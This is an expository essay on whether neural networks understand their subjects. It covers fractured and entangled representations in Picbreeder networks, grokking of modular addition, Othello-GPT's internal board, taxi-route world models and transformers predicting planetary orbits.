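To compare the networks, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another closes an eye. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. When weights are varied in the trained skull, it loses its symmetry and breaks up into meaningless distortions. In the trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem, and the stem's colour shifts along with the background.

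The pictures of individual neurons fit these results. The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct pictures, which are symmetric from early in the network, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures in all 12 inner layers are patchworks of irregular shapes, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if it holds the same information in several disconnected pieces where one would do. Suppose one network sets the brightness of both eyes with a single weight w, while another uses u for the left eye and v for the right. With all three weights at 1, the faces are identical. Lowering w to 0.5 dims both eyes, but lowering u dims only the left one. The network trained to draw a butterfly is like the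 second network, with separate machinery for each wing.

"Entangled" has the same sense here as it did for face generators. Suppose the size of the eyes E and the size of the mouth M depend on two weights, p and q:

E = p − q  
M = 2q − p

With p = 3 and q = 2, the eyes and mouth both have size 1. Raising p to 4 doubles the size of the eyes and makes the mouth disappear. In the face generators, much of the entanglement reflected correlations in the photographs. The apple network learned from one picture, so its entanglement can't have come from a correlation between apples and stems across many examples.

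### What identical output leaves out

The evolved network has the better representation under the manipulability definition, even though the two networks' outputs match at every pixel. Testing the two programs for falling objects at a new time would reveal the difference between them. The skull networks' outputs already cover every input in their domain, so examining those outputs more thoroughly would not help. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation and still differ under intervention.

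A defender of an ability-based account could reply that the networks do differ in an ability, which is how easily each could learn to draw something new. Kumar and colleagues expect this difference because small changes to the evolved network tend to produce other plausible skulls. They reasonably infer it from the sweeps, but they did not test it by training both networks on a second picture. The difference also has no practical importance if nobody will ever want a picture other than this skull. Wilkenfeld's definition allows for this, since which manipulations count as useful depends on the context.

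The skulls also show that the two accounts of understanding Wilkenfeld has defended, one based on compression and the other on manipulating representations, can conflict. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw or the eyelids, because a picture that never changes doesn't need any. Such a description would compress the picture very well but be hard to manipulate.

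They go on to say that the evolved network understands the skull's symmetry, which seems too generous. The network reuses one mechanism for both sides, as we would want from a system that understood symmetry, but it can't change its own weights, and it uses the symmetry only to draw one picture. The comparison does show that representations behind the same output can differ greatly in quality.

### Whether the comparison is fair

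The trained network may be just as well organised, but with its controls spread over several weights. In the small example above, raising p by 2 and q by 1 enlarges the eyes without changing the mouth, so changing the weights in the right combination removes the entanglement. It would be unfair to fault the skull network for lacking single-weight controls, since no single entry of a face generator's latent vector controls smiling either.

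Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its directions of greatest variation, using principal component analysis, and the trained network looked only slightly tidier. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, and the evolved skull still changed sensibly while the trained one still fell apart. This shows that sensible directions of change are much rarer in the trained network, but not that there are none, since researchers found the smile direction by searching with labelled faces and would have been unlikely to find it at random. Kumar and colleagues accept that they have not tried every possible transformation. Even an unlimited search could not settle the matter, because a flexible enough mapping can find almost any structure in a network.

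Another worry is that people chose the evolved pictures at every step, and people like symmetry. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley had the same evolutionary algorithm try to reproduce Picbreeder pictures without human selection, and it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. So evolution alone doesn't explain the skull network's tidy structure. Human taste, the lack of a fixed target and the gradual growth of the network may all have contributed. Comparing the two skull networks gives good evidence that a better representation exists, but much weaker evidence about what produces one, because it can't separate these factors.

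Networks with only the common kind of neuron came out just as disorderly, so the unusual bell-curve and sine neurons did not cause the disorder. The sweeps are judged by eye, but Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed both networks at their best and published all the others.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced human judgment with a model that answers questions about images. They changed each weight slightly in turn, asked the model whether the result still showed a skull, and scored the network by the share of weights that passed. The score is consistent but incomplete. It tests whether the altered representation is still one of a skull, which is among Wilkenfeld's conditions, but not whether the alteration is useful, so a weight that has no effect would pass.

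Their results make gradient descent look less hopeless. They removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated another neuron's, retrained what was left, and repeated this until one network had shrunk from 5,477 weights to 343. Many of its remaining neurons were symmetric. When standard methods removed the same number of weights, the networks scored zero on all three pictures. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly with more or fewer.

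### Evidence from larger models

Kumar and colleagues compare a single skull to everything a larger model can do, because the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. This is their answer to the objection that we can learn little about a language model from a network that draws one skull. Explaining the analogy doesn't show that it holds, so they also looked for signs of fracture in the behaviour of large models.

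GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9, but it answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. It could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but it could not draw an ape doing so. In each pair, the model seems to have a skill but lack it in a similar case, as one would expect if it had learned the skill in separate pieces.

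There were few trials, only three for each version of the text tasks, and other explanations are possible. Replacing words in a sentence, unlike replacing numbers, conflicts with a strong habit of writing grammatical English. GPT-4 got the animals right, and Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its ways of adding or may just have seen enough examples to hide the fracture. Both are possible, but if failures count as evidence of fracture and successes don't count against it, no set of answers could refute the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the model.

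Some researchers have found better organisation inside networks than the skulls would suggest. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to predict sequences with several separate hidden causes. The networks represented the causes separately, even when they had ample room to represent every combination jointly. This counts against the idea that gradient descent always entangles representations, at least when the data divide cleanly. It is weaker evidence against fracture, since a network could represent addition separately from grammar and still have three different ways of adding.

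Two of the original team have since tried to improve the training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw the butterfly while a small helper network was trained to compress its activations. In one version, the helper reduced each neuron's whole picture to two numbers and then rebuilt it. The main network was rewarded both for matching the butterfly and for being easy to rebuild, which favours regular patterns over arbitrary ones. The best results were visibly more symmetric than those of ordinary training, but this depended on the random starting weights, and other results were not. The butterfly's small body also came out slightly wrong.

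They then used the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the most effective helper, the network typically needed 8,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen, compared with 98,000 without a helper. So more regular representations may help with learning as well as looking better. But in some versions a helper with random, untrained parameters also sped up learning, which suggests that any tight restriction on the activations provides part of the benefit.

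Nobody has yet tried this on a large language model. Sheppard and colleagues find the evidence on these models mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week. But GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3 per cent when the wording of a prompt changed but its meaning didn't. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a model's representations are better for subjects with plenty of training data, so one model could have a unified representation of weekdays and a fractured one of an obscure branch of law.

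### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn reaches a similar view from the philosophy of science. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often understand their subjects but fall short of the scientific ideal in three ways.

- Their understanding is symbolically misaligned, meaning that their internal variables don't match the ones that naturally describe the subject. The trained apple network, which has no separate parts for fruit, stem and background, would be an example.
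- It is not explicitly reductive. It doesn't set out how the subject's behaviour follows from something more basic.
- It is only weakly unifying. It relies on many pieces that each work locally, where a few principles used again and again would cover everything.

Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, illustrates the differences with three students of arithmetic. The first has memorised many sums, so knowing 7 + 5 doesn't help her work out 8 + 5. The second knows how to add by lining up the digits and carrying. The third can also derive that procedure from the way we write numbers, and so has the reductive understanding that the other two lack.

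He gives three reasons to expect networks to resemble the student who memorises. Patchwork solutions are plentiful, because a large network has the capacity to treat each region of its inputs separately. Gradient descent tends to find them early, because it is easier to fix errors one region at a time than to find one rule that covers many regions. Once the patchwork gives the right answers in training, nothing pushes the network to reorganise. The trained skull fits this last reason well, because its error was already tiny and a more symmetric interior would hardly have reduced it.

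The evidence varies in strength. Freeborn cites the experiments in which networks memorised random labels, which show that patchworks are available but not that networks settle for them on real data. More to the point are studies of shortcuts, in which image classifiers relied on texture or background when the task was to recognise the object. He also trained a small network on the surface of a doughnut. It got the overall shape right, hole included, but built it from many flat facets. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because any network with the common kind of neuron produces flat pieces, however well organised it is. Two such neurons can compute the distance of a point from the vertical axis:

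|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A network that used only this in place of x would draw perfectly symmetric pictures, and they would still be made of flat pieces.

Freeborn expects a network to find a unified solution rather than a patchwork when its training strongly favours simple solutions and the subject has a regularity simple enough to discover. The helper network that tidied up the butterfly adds roughly this kind of pressure towards simplicity, and the butterfly's symmetry is such a regularity.

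The hypothesis explains how one system can be excellent at some things and poor at others that seem easier. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one of the same sort, because she uses the same principles for both. In a patchwork, the hard problem may fall where the training data were dense and the local piece is good, and the easy one where the data were sparse, so success on one is no evidence of success on the other. This would account for the conflicting reactions that Freeborn starts from, amazement at what the models can do and disbelief at how they fail.

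But it doesn't fully explain any particular failure until somebody identifies the pieces, since we could describe almost any uneven record as a patchwork after the fact. Freeborn argues that one must first ask whether a language model understands language, and only then whether that gives it any understanding of the world. He develops his account on simpler systems, where it is clearer what the network is supposed to have understood.

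## A network that learns addition: from memorised pairs to a rule

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could chat sensibly for an hour by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it never gives a silly answer.

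Block writes about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but the argument carries over to understanding. If the machine doesn't understand, then the ability to give good answers, however broad, isn't enough for understanding, and we have to look at how a system produces its answers. The system need not work the way people do, since Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He denies that the machine is intelligent because a programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

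Nobody could build this machine, because by the estimate Block discusses it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that we should deny the machine intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. Block can't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, beyond a certain "richness". It helps to look at a real network with a problem small enough for a table, because the network starts by storing answers and ends by computing them.

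### The long delay

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If the sum reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They gave it each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

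The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs, much as a lookup table of the training pairs would. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes.

Researchers call this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. Their network for division modulo 97 fitted the half of the table it was trained on in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

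They compare the task to filling in a Sudoku. With more of the table to learn from, the delay shrinks or disappears. But for some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the entries they were trained on, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table, at least in the training time allowed.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does with a pair of numbers a and b.

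1. It turns them into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), adds up the scores for several frequencies, and picks the answer with the highest total.

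A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that a + b − c is a multiple of 113. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

With k = 1, each hour on the clock is a turn of about 3.2 degrees, so for 110 + 5 the angles are 350.4 and 15.9 degrees. They add up to about 366.4 degrees, which points the same way as 6.4 degrees, the angle for 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but the answer 3 scores about 0.998, so a tiny error inside the network could put the wrong answer ahead. With k = 14, each hour is a turn of 44.6 degrees, and the score for 3 drops to about 0.71.

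But frequency 14 has a close rival of its own. Eight hours at this frequency make 8 × 14 = 112 small steps, one short of a full turn, so the answer 10 now scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the 113 answers at the same evenly spaced points around the circle, only in a different order, and the right answer always has a wrong one on either side. Fortunately these neighbours differ from one frequency to another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five:

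| Frequency k | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 10 | Answer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Only the right answer scores well at every frequency. If all five frequencies count equally, the best wrong answers, 18 and 99, each total 2.59, about 2.4 less than the right answer. At any single frequency, the gap is less than 0.002.

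This network's own layers take representations of 110 and 5 and produce a representation of their sum, whereas a researcher added the smile vectors. This comes much closer to Wilkenfeld's definition, in which the thinker modifies her own representation.

### Checking the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues tested their proposed mechanism by intervening on the network, because an observer can read a mechanism into almost anything. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely fitted a single-frequency formula, and replacing them with their formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the final scores severely impaired its performance, whereas deleting everything except the five reduced its error by 70 per cent. The formulas are also far too simple to contain thousands of answers themselves, unlike the flexible mappings that can match an untrained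 network to an algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to study the delay, measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the frequencies. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually developed a mechanism for adding angles, but its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and the test results jumped only after that. A test at pass 9,000 would have given little sign of the mechanism, although it was largely in place, much as ordinary prompts failed to elicit what the small diffusion model could already draw.

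Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Adding angles takes smaller parameters than storing thousands of answers, so the penalty favours the rule even when both fit the training data perfectly. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restriction. Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay, though very late, so the penalty seems very helpful but not always necessary.

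### Two ways to measure the change

Freeborn uses modular addition as his clearest case of a system that moves from memorising to understanding. On his account, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it.
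- Bridge principles, the fixed links described earlier, connect the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Here the target is addition modulo 113, and the property is the right answer to each pair. Under the bridge principles, each symbol stands for a number and the highest-scoring output is the network's answer. During grokking, the network comes to meet the second criterion.

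To say what memorising is, Freeborn uses description length, which Wilkenfeld also borrowed. A hypothesis H compresses the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits, so listing all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. If H is a complete table, L(D | H) is zero because nothing remains to describe, but L(H) is about 87,000 bits, so the total is no shorter than listing the answers. The rule "Add the numbers and subtract 113 if you can" takes only a few hundred bits and also leaves nothing to describe. Each new pair would lengthen the table but not the rule.

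The inequality is awkward to apply to an actual network. Nanda and colleagues' network has over 200,000 parameters, so the file that stores it is many times longer than the table. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out that much of such a file is random noise left over from training. They replaced the parameters with coarser ones that barely affected performance on the training data, then compressed the result and measured the file's size. In networks trained with suitable restrictions, this size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to generalise. Networks trained without restrictions never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

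*Grokking as Compression* (2023) found a similar fall on addition modulo 31, using a measure that roughly counts how many different linear formulas a network applies to its inputs. These results show that the networks became simpler, but not that any of them had a shorter description than a table, because a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity. Freeborn's practical test avoids this difficulty by checking whether a system's description grows in proportion to the number of examples, as a table's does.

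He then measures degrees of understanding by how far the system compresses the stable regularities in its target, and by how wide a range of changes leaves its predictions correct. The second measure counts only changes that preserve whatever determines the answer. For instance, 110 + 5, 111 + 4 and 112 + 3 all have the same answer. A network that follows the rule gets all three right, whereas one that memorises may get only one right.

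Freeborn expects the two measures to rise together, and during grokking they do. But a complete table of all 12,769 answers would survive every change of this kind without any compression. Block's machine is a much larger table of the same kind. Anyone who agrees with Block that it has the intelligence of a toaster therefore can't accept that a wide range makes up for a lack of compression, and Freeborn accordingly treats some compression as necessary.

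Networks that give the same answers can also differ in how compactly they represent the rule. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while a simpler kind of network used all available frequencies, which would be 56 for modulus 113. The transformers presumably understand modular addition better by Freeborn's first measure.

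Freeborn also repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer, weight decay and 60 per cent of the pairs, and saw the same long delay. For each candidate answer, he treated the network's scores as a grid with one entry per pair and broke the grid down into waves. A memorised grid would typically need a broad mixture of waves, but his network's scores were concentrated in a few, as expected if the scores depended only on a + b. He did not trace the mechanism in detail, so the result supports the earlier analysis without adding to it.

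### One modulus, and no other arithmetic

One objection is that this network can't add modulo 112, let alone count objects. Freeborn agrees that nothing suggests it has a general grasp of arithmetic. It isn't even obvious that what it has learned is addition in particular. Power and colleagues note that when every number is an arbitrary symbol, multiplication modulo a prime p, excluding zero, is the same problem as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

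Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, and 2 to the power 3 is 3 modulo 5, the right answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication adds exponents in this way. Its method had looked messier than that of the addition networks only because researchers had analysed it in terms suited to addition.

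So the network has mastered a pattern that clocks, sums and products can share, and the pattern is about sums only because we label it that way. This limits what the network understands, but it doesn't show that the network understands nothing. It has learned all of one small structure but almost none of what a child knows about numbers, such as that five is the number of fingers on her hand. In most contexts it is false to say that the network understands addition, though a speaker who means only the structure can defend saying that it understands addition modulo 113.

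A network can also apply such a mechanism more widely without relearning it. The model in *Assign and Add* (2026) learned modular addition with plain numbers and with letters that stood for numbers, and it used one adding mechanism for both. When b was 3, adding b and 4 produced nearly the same internal state just before the last layer as adding 3 and 4.

### Compressing the wrong pattern

A system may also compress its data by finding a regularity barely related to the subject, as the image classifiers that relied on backgrounds did. Something similar could happen with addition, because 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs have a sum below 113 and need no subtraction. A network trained only on those pairs could compress them perfectly with ordinary addition, but that rule would give no valid answer for 110 + 5.

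In the actual experiments, the training pairs were chosen at random from the whole table, and the researchers could test every remaining pair. Such a test rules out a pattern that fits only the training data, but few subjects are small enough to test this completely. Freeborn answers more generally that compression counts only if it captures what stays the same under the relevant changes. He admits that our interests determine which changes are relevant. His first measure therefore depends on his second, and a claim about how much a network understands depends on what someone chooses to vary.

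### Sums inside language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else, and some also use circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents numbers on a helix, which winds round like a circle while also advancing as the number grows. To add a and b, the models manipulate the helices for the two numbers to produce the helix for a + b. Interventions confirmed that the helix affects the answers.

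Clocks can appear in ordinary addition because a model that writes a long answer in blocks of three digits has to work out each block modulo 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained on such sums developed circular representations. When the whole answer fitted into a single block, whether they did so depended on the training method. The paper also found wave patterns in the number representations of language models generally, but only some models had organised them so that a simple linear probe could separate the numbers. Wave patterns alone therefore don't show that a model adds by rotation.

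Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues which found that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or the general rule. He takes this as an example of fractured understanding. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes some of the parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron responds to the last digit of the sum, another to the tens digit, and another to whether the sum is odd or even. Other researchers had found similar digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

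Yet a collection of parts can work as a general method. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 finding that the same Llama model has one base-ten mechanism for addition and reuses it for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers instead of using a separate mechanism that counts in cycles of twelve. The mechanism consists of several circles, with periods from 2 to 100, so "heuristics" and "one mechanism" may partly describe the same machinery at different scales. Beckmann and Queloz call it principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces memorised facts, but they stress that in language models such circuits coexist with cruder methods, whereas the small network largely lost its memorised answers.

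The mistakes are also informative, because pupils who know the method but lose track of a carry make the same kinds of mistake, and a table with missing entries would not. *Close enough?* (2026) recounts earlier work on sums of about ten digits, in which wrong answers tended to be off by one because noise had pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that the internal states of models adding several numbers are organised around the digits 0 to 9. The state at each position depends on the sum of that column's digits, the carry from the column before and the correct digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions that models have separate groups of neurons for each decimal place, which would explain why they sometimes get one digit wrong and the rest right.

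## Othello boards and planetary orbits: what sequence predictors learn

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word. Some people doubt that this can teach a network anything beyond which words tend to follow which. Games and planetary orbits are good tests of this because researchers know exactly what produced the sequences. They look inside the network for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of what the data describe and affects what the network does. A network trained only on lists of Othello moves contained a representation of the board. Another network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when researchers retrained it to predict forces, its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation.

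### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the middle at the start. A player must place each new disc so that it traps at least one of her opponent's discs in a straight line between two of her own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a single move can change the colours of many discs.

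Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares, and the network had to predict the next square. Every square had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that B4 is next to C4, that the discs have two colours, or that there is a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

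Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games from which they had left out every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This network chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time in games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A small non-linear probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong at the best layer. The fair comparison is an untrained network, on which the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong. Always guessing "empty" would get 47 per cent wrong.

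To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations one square at a time, until the probe's output for E6, say, changed from white to black. Later layers tended to reverse the change, using information that the edit had not touched, so the researchers repeated the edit in every later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.

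Another 1,000 of the altered boards could not occur in any legal game. On these, the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No table of past games has an entry for an impossible board, so this is good evidence that the network works out legal moves from its representation of the squares. Like the addition network, it does this in ordinary use, without a researcher's help.

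### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent in these experiments, so the representation seemed to be non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

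A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let s be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc is then

c = s × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can read s and t separately but can't multiply them. A non-linear probe can, which is why the earlier ones succeeded. Storing s is also the more economical choice, since the rules are the same for both players and the network has to predict moves for each of them in turn.

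With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a vector to the activations, much as one can add a smile to an image of a face. Adding a "mine" vector to change a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced it to 0.02.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network first works out the board and then the moves. As the board fills up, any empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder clues may be enough to find one. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside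 other methods.

### One rule or a thousand

The board representation could be accurate even if the network computes it in a messy way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes one rule the network uses. If someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This guess is sensible because a disc on A4 may have captured the discs beside it, but it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

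The network picks out legal moves in a similar way. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, individual neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves. The report's best guess is that the network has many independent local rules, although its evidence doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm as well.

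Readers commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reasonably replied that the network's local rules may amount to one algorithm carried out in parallel, if a short recipe generates them all. The obvious algorithm replays the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many things at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs, and nobody would see the short algorithm behind them without the source code.

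Nobody has shown that such a recipe exists. A person who knows how capturing works could play on a larger board straight away, whereas rules tied to particular squares, such as A4 and B4, wouldn't cover the added squares. So Othello-GPT seems to have a good representation of the position, but how well it represents the rules remains an open question. Freeborn has this sort of case in mind when he calls a network's understanding fractured.

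### A map of Manhattan

A model's legal moves can be poor evidence that it has a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

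In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between intersections in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was legal nearly every time. But when the researchers drew the street map that the routes implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route-finding also broke down when they were forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

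Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these networks, trained on random walks around the city, and reached a different conclusion. They could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for nearly all intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the vector for its current intersection and adding the vector for another. The network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new place in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8 per cent when they used the vectors of random intersections.

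The evidence for the streets is a little weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues put the vector for an intersection into the network and followed it with a move, the correct next intersection became the most active one for 77 per cent of streets. A probe trained to predict the next intersection was right 89 per cent of the time.

The map came out badly partly because the network does not track the taxi's position reliably. It packs more than 4,500 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so their vectors overlap. On long rides that are still far from their goal, which hardly ever occurred in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The vector for another intersection can then become the most active, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Continually reinforcing the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5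 to 97.3 per cent, and success on the detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. More than a quarter of detours still failed, so the weakened signal explains only part of the network's errors.

The reply also holds only for the network trained on random walks. In two others, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the researchers could read fewer than a fifth of the intersections with the same accuracy, and those networks almost never completed a detour. The original verdict seems about right for these two, whose training routes showed little of how the side streets connect.

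*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task, but wider ones hardly improved. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised the accuracy of the street probe from 82 to 95 per cent. They recommend studying separately how a network represents its world, keeps track of its place in it and chooses where to go. This approach suits a graded view of understanding better than asking whether the network "has a world model".

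### Good predictions and a bad law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that can predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

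Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, and it could predict an orbit accurately many steps ahead.

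To find out what the network had learned, they used an inductive bias test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave the matter open. Two pupils who see the numbers 1, 2, 4 may continue with 8 or with 7, and the choice suggests which rule each had in mind. The test works in four steps:

1. Choose the state that a good theory says is all that matters. For a planet, this is its mass and the sun's, together with its position and velocity relative to the sun.
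2. Make up a small task whose answers depend only on that state, and retrain the network on a few examples.
3. See how the network answers cases that it has not been given.
4. Repeat this with many such tasks, and check whether the network treats cases with similar states alike and cases with different states differently.

Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 tasks of 100 examples each and compared the network with a simple model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

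They then retrained it to predict the force itself. Newton's law says that

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. To see what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple model that had the true state.

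These five formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow any simple law that holds from one sample to the next. They probably shouldn't be taken as five laws inside the network, because the program has to return a formula even if no simple one fits, and each time it worked from a different sample of the same network's predictions.

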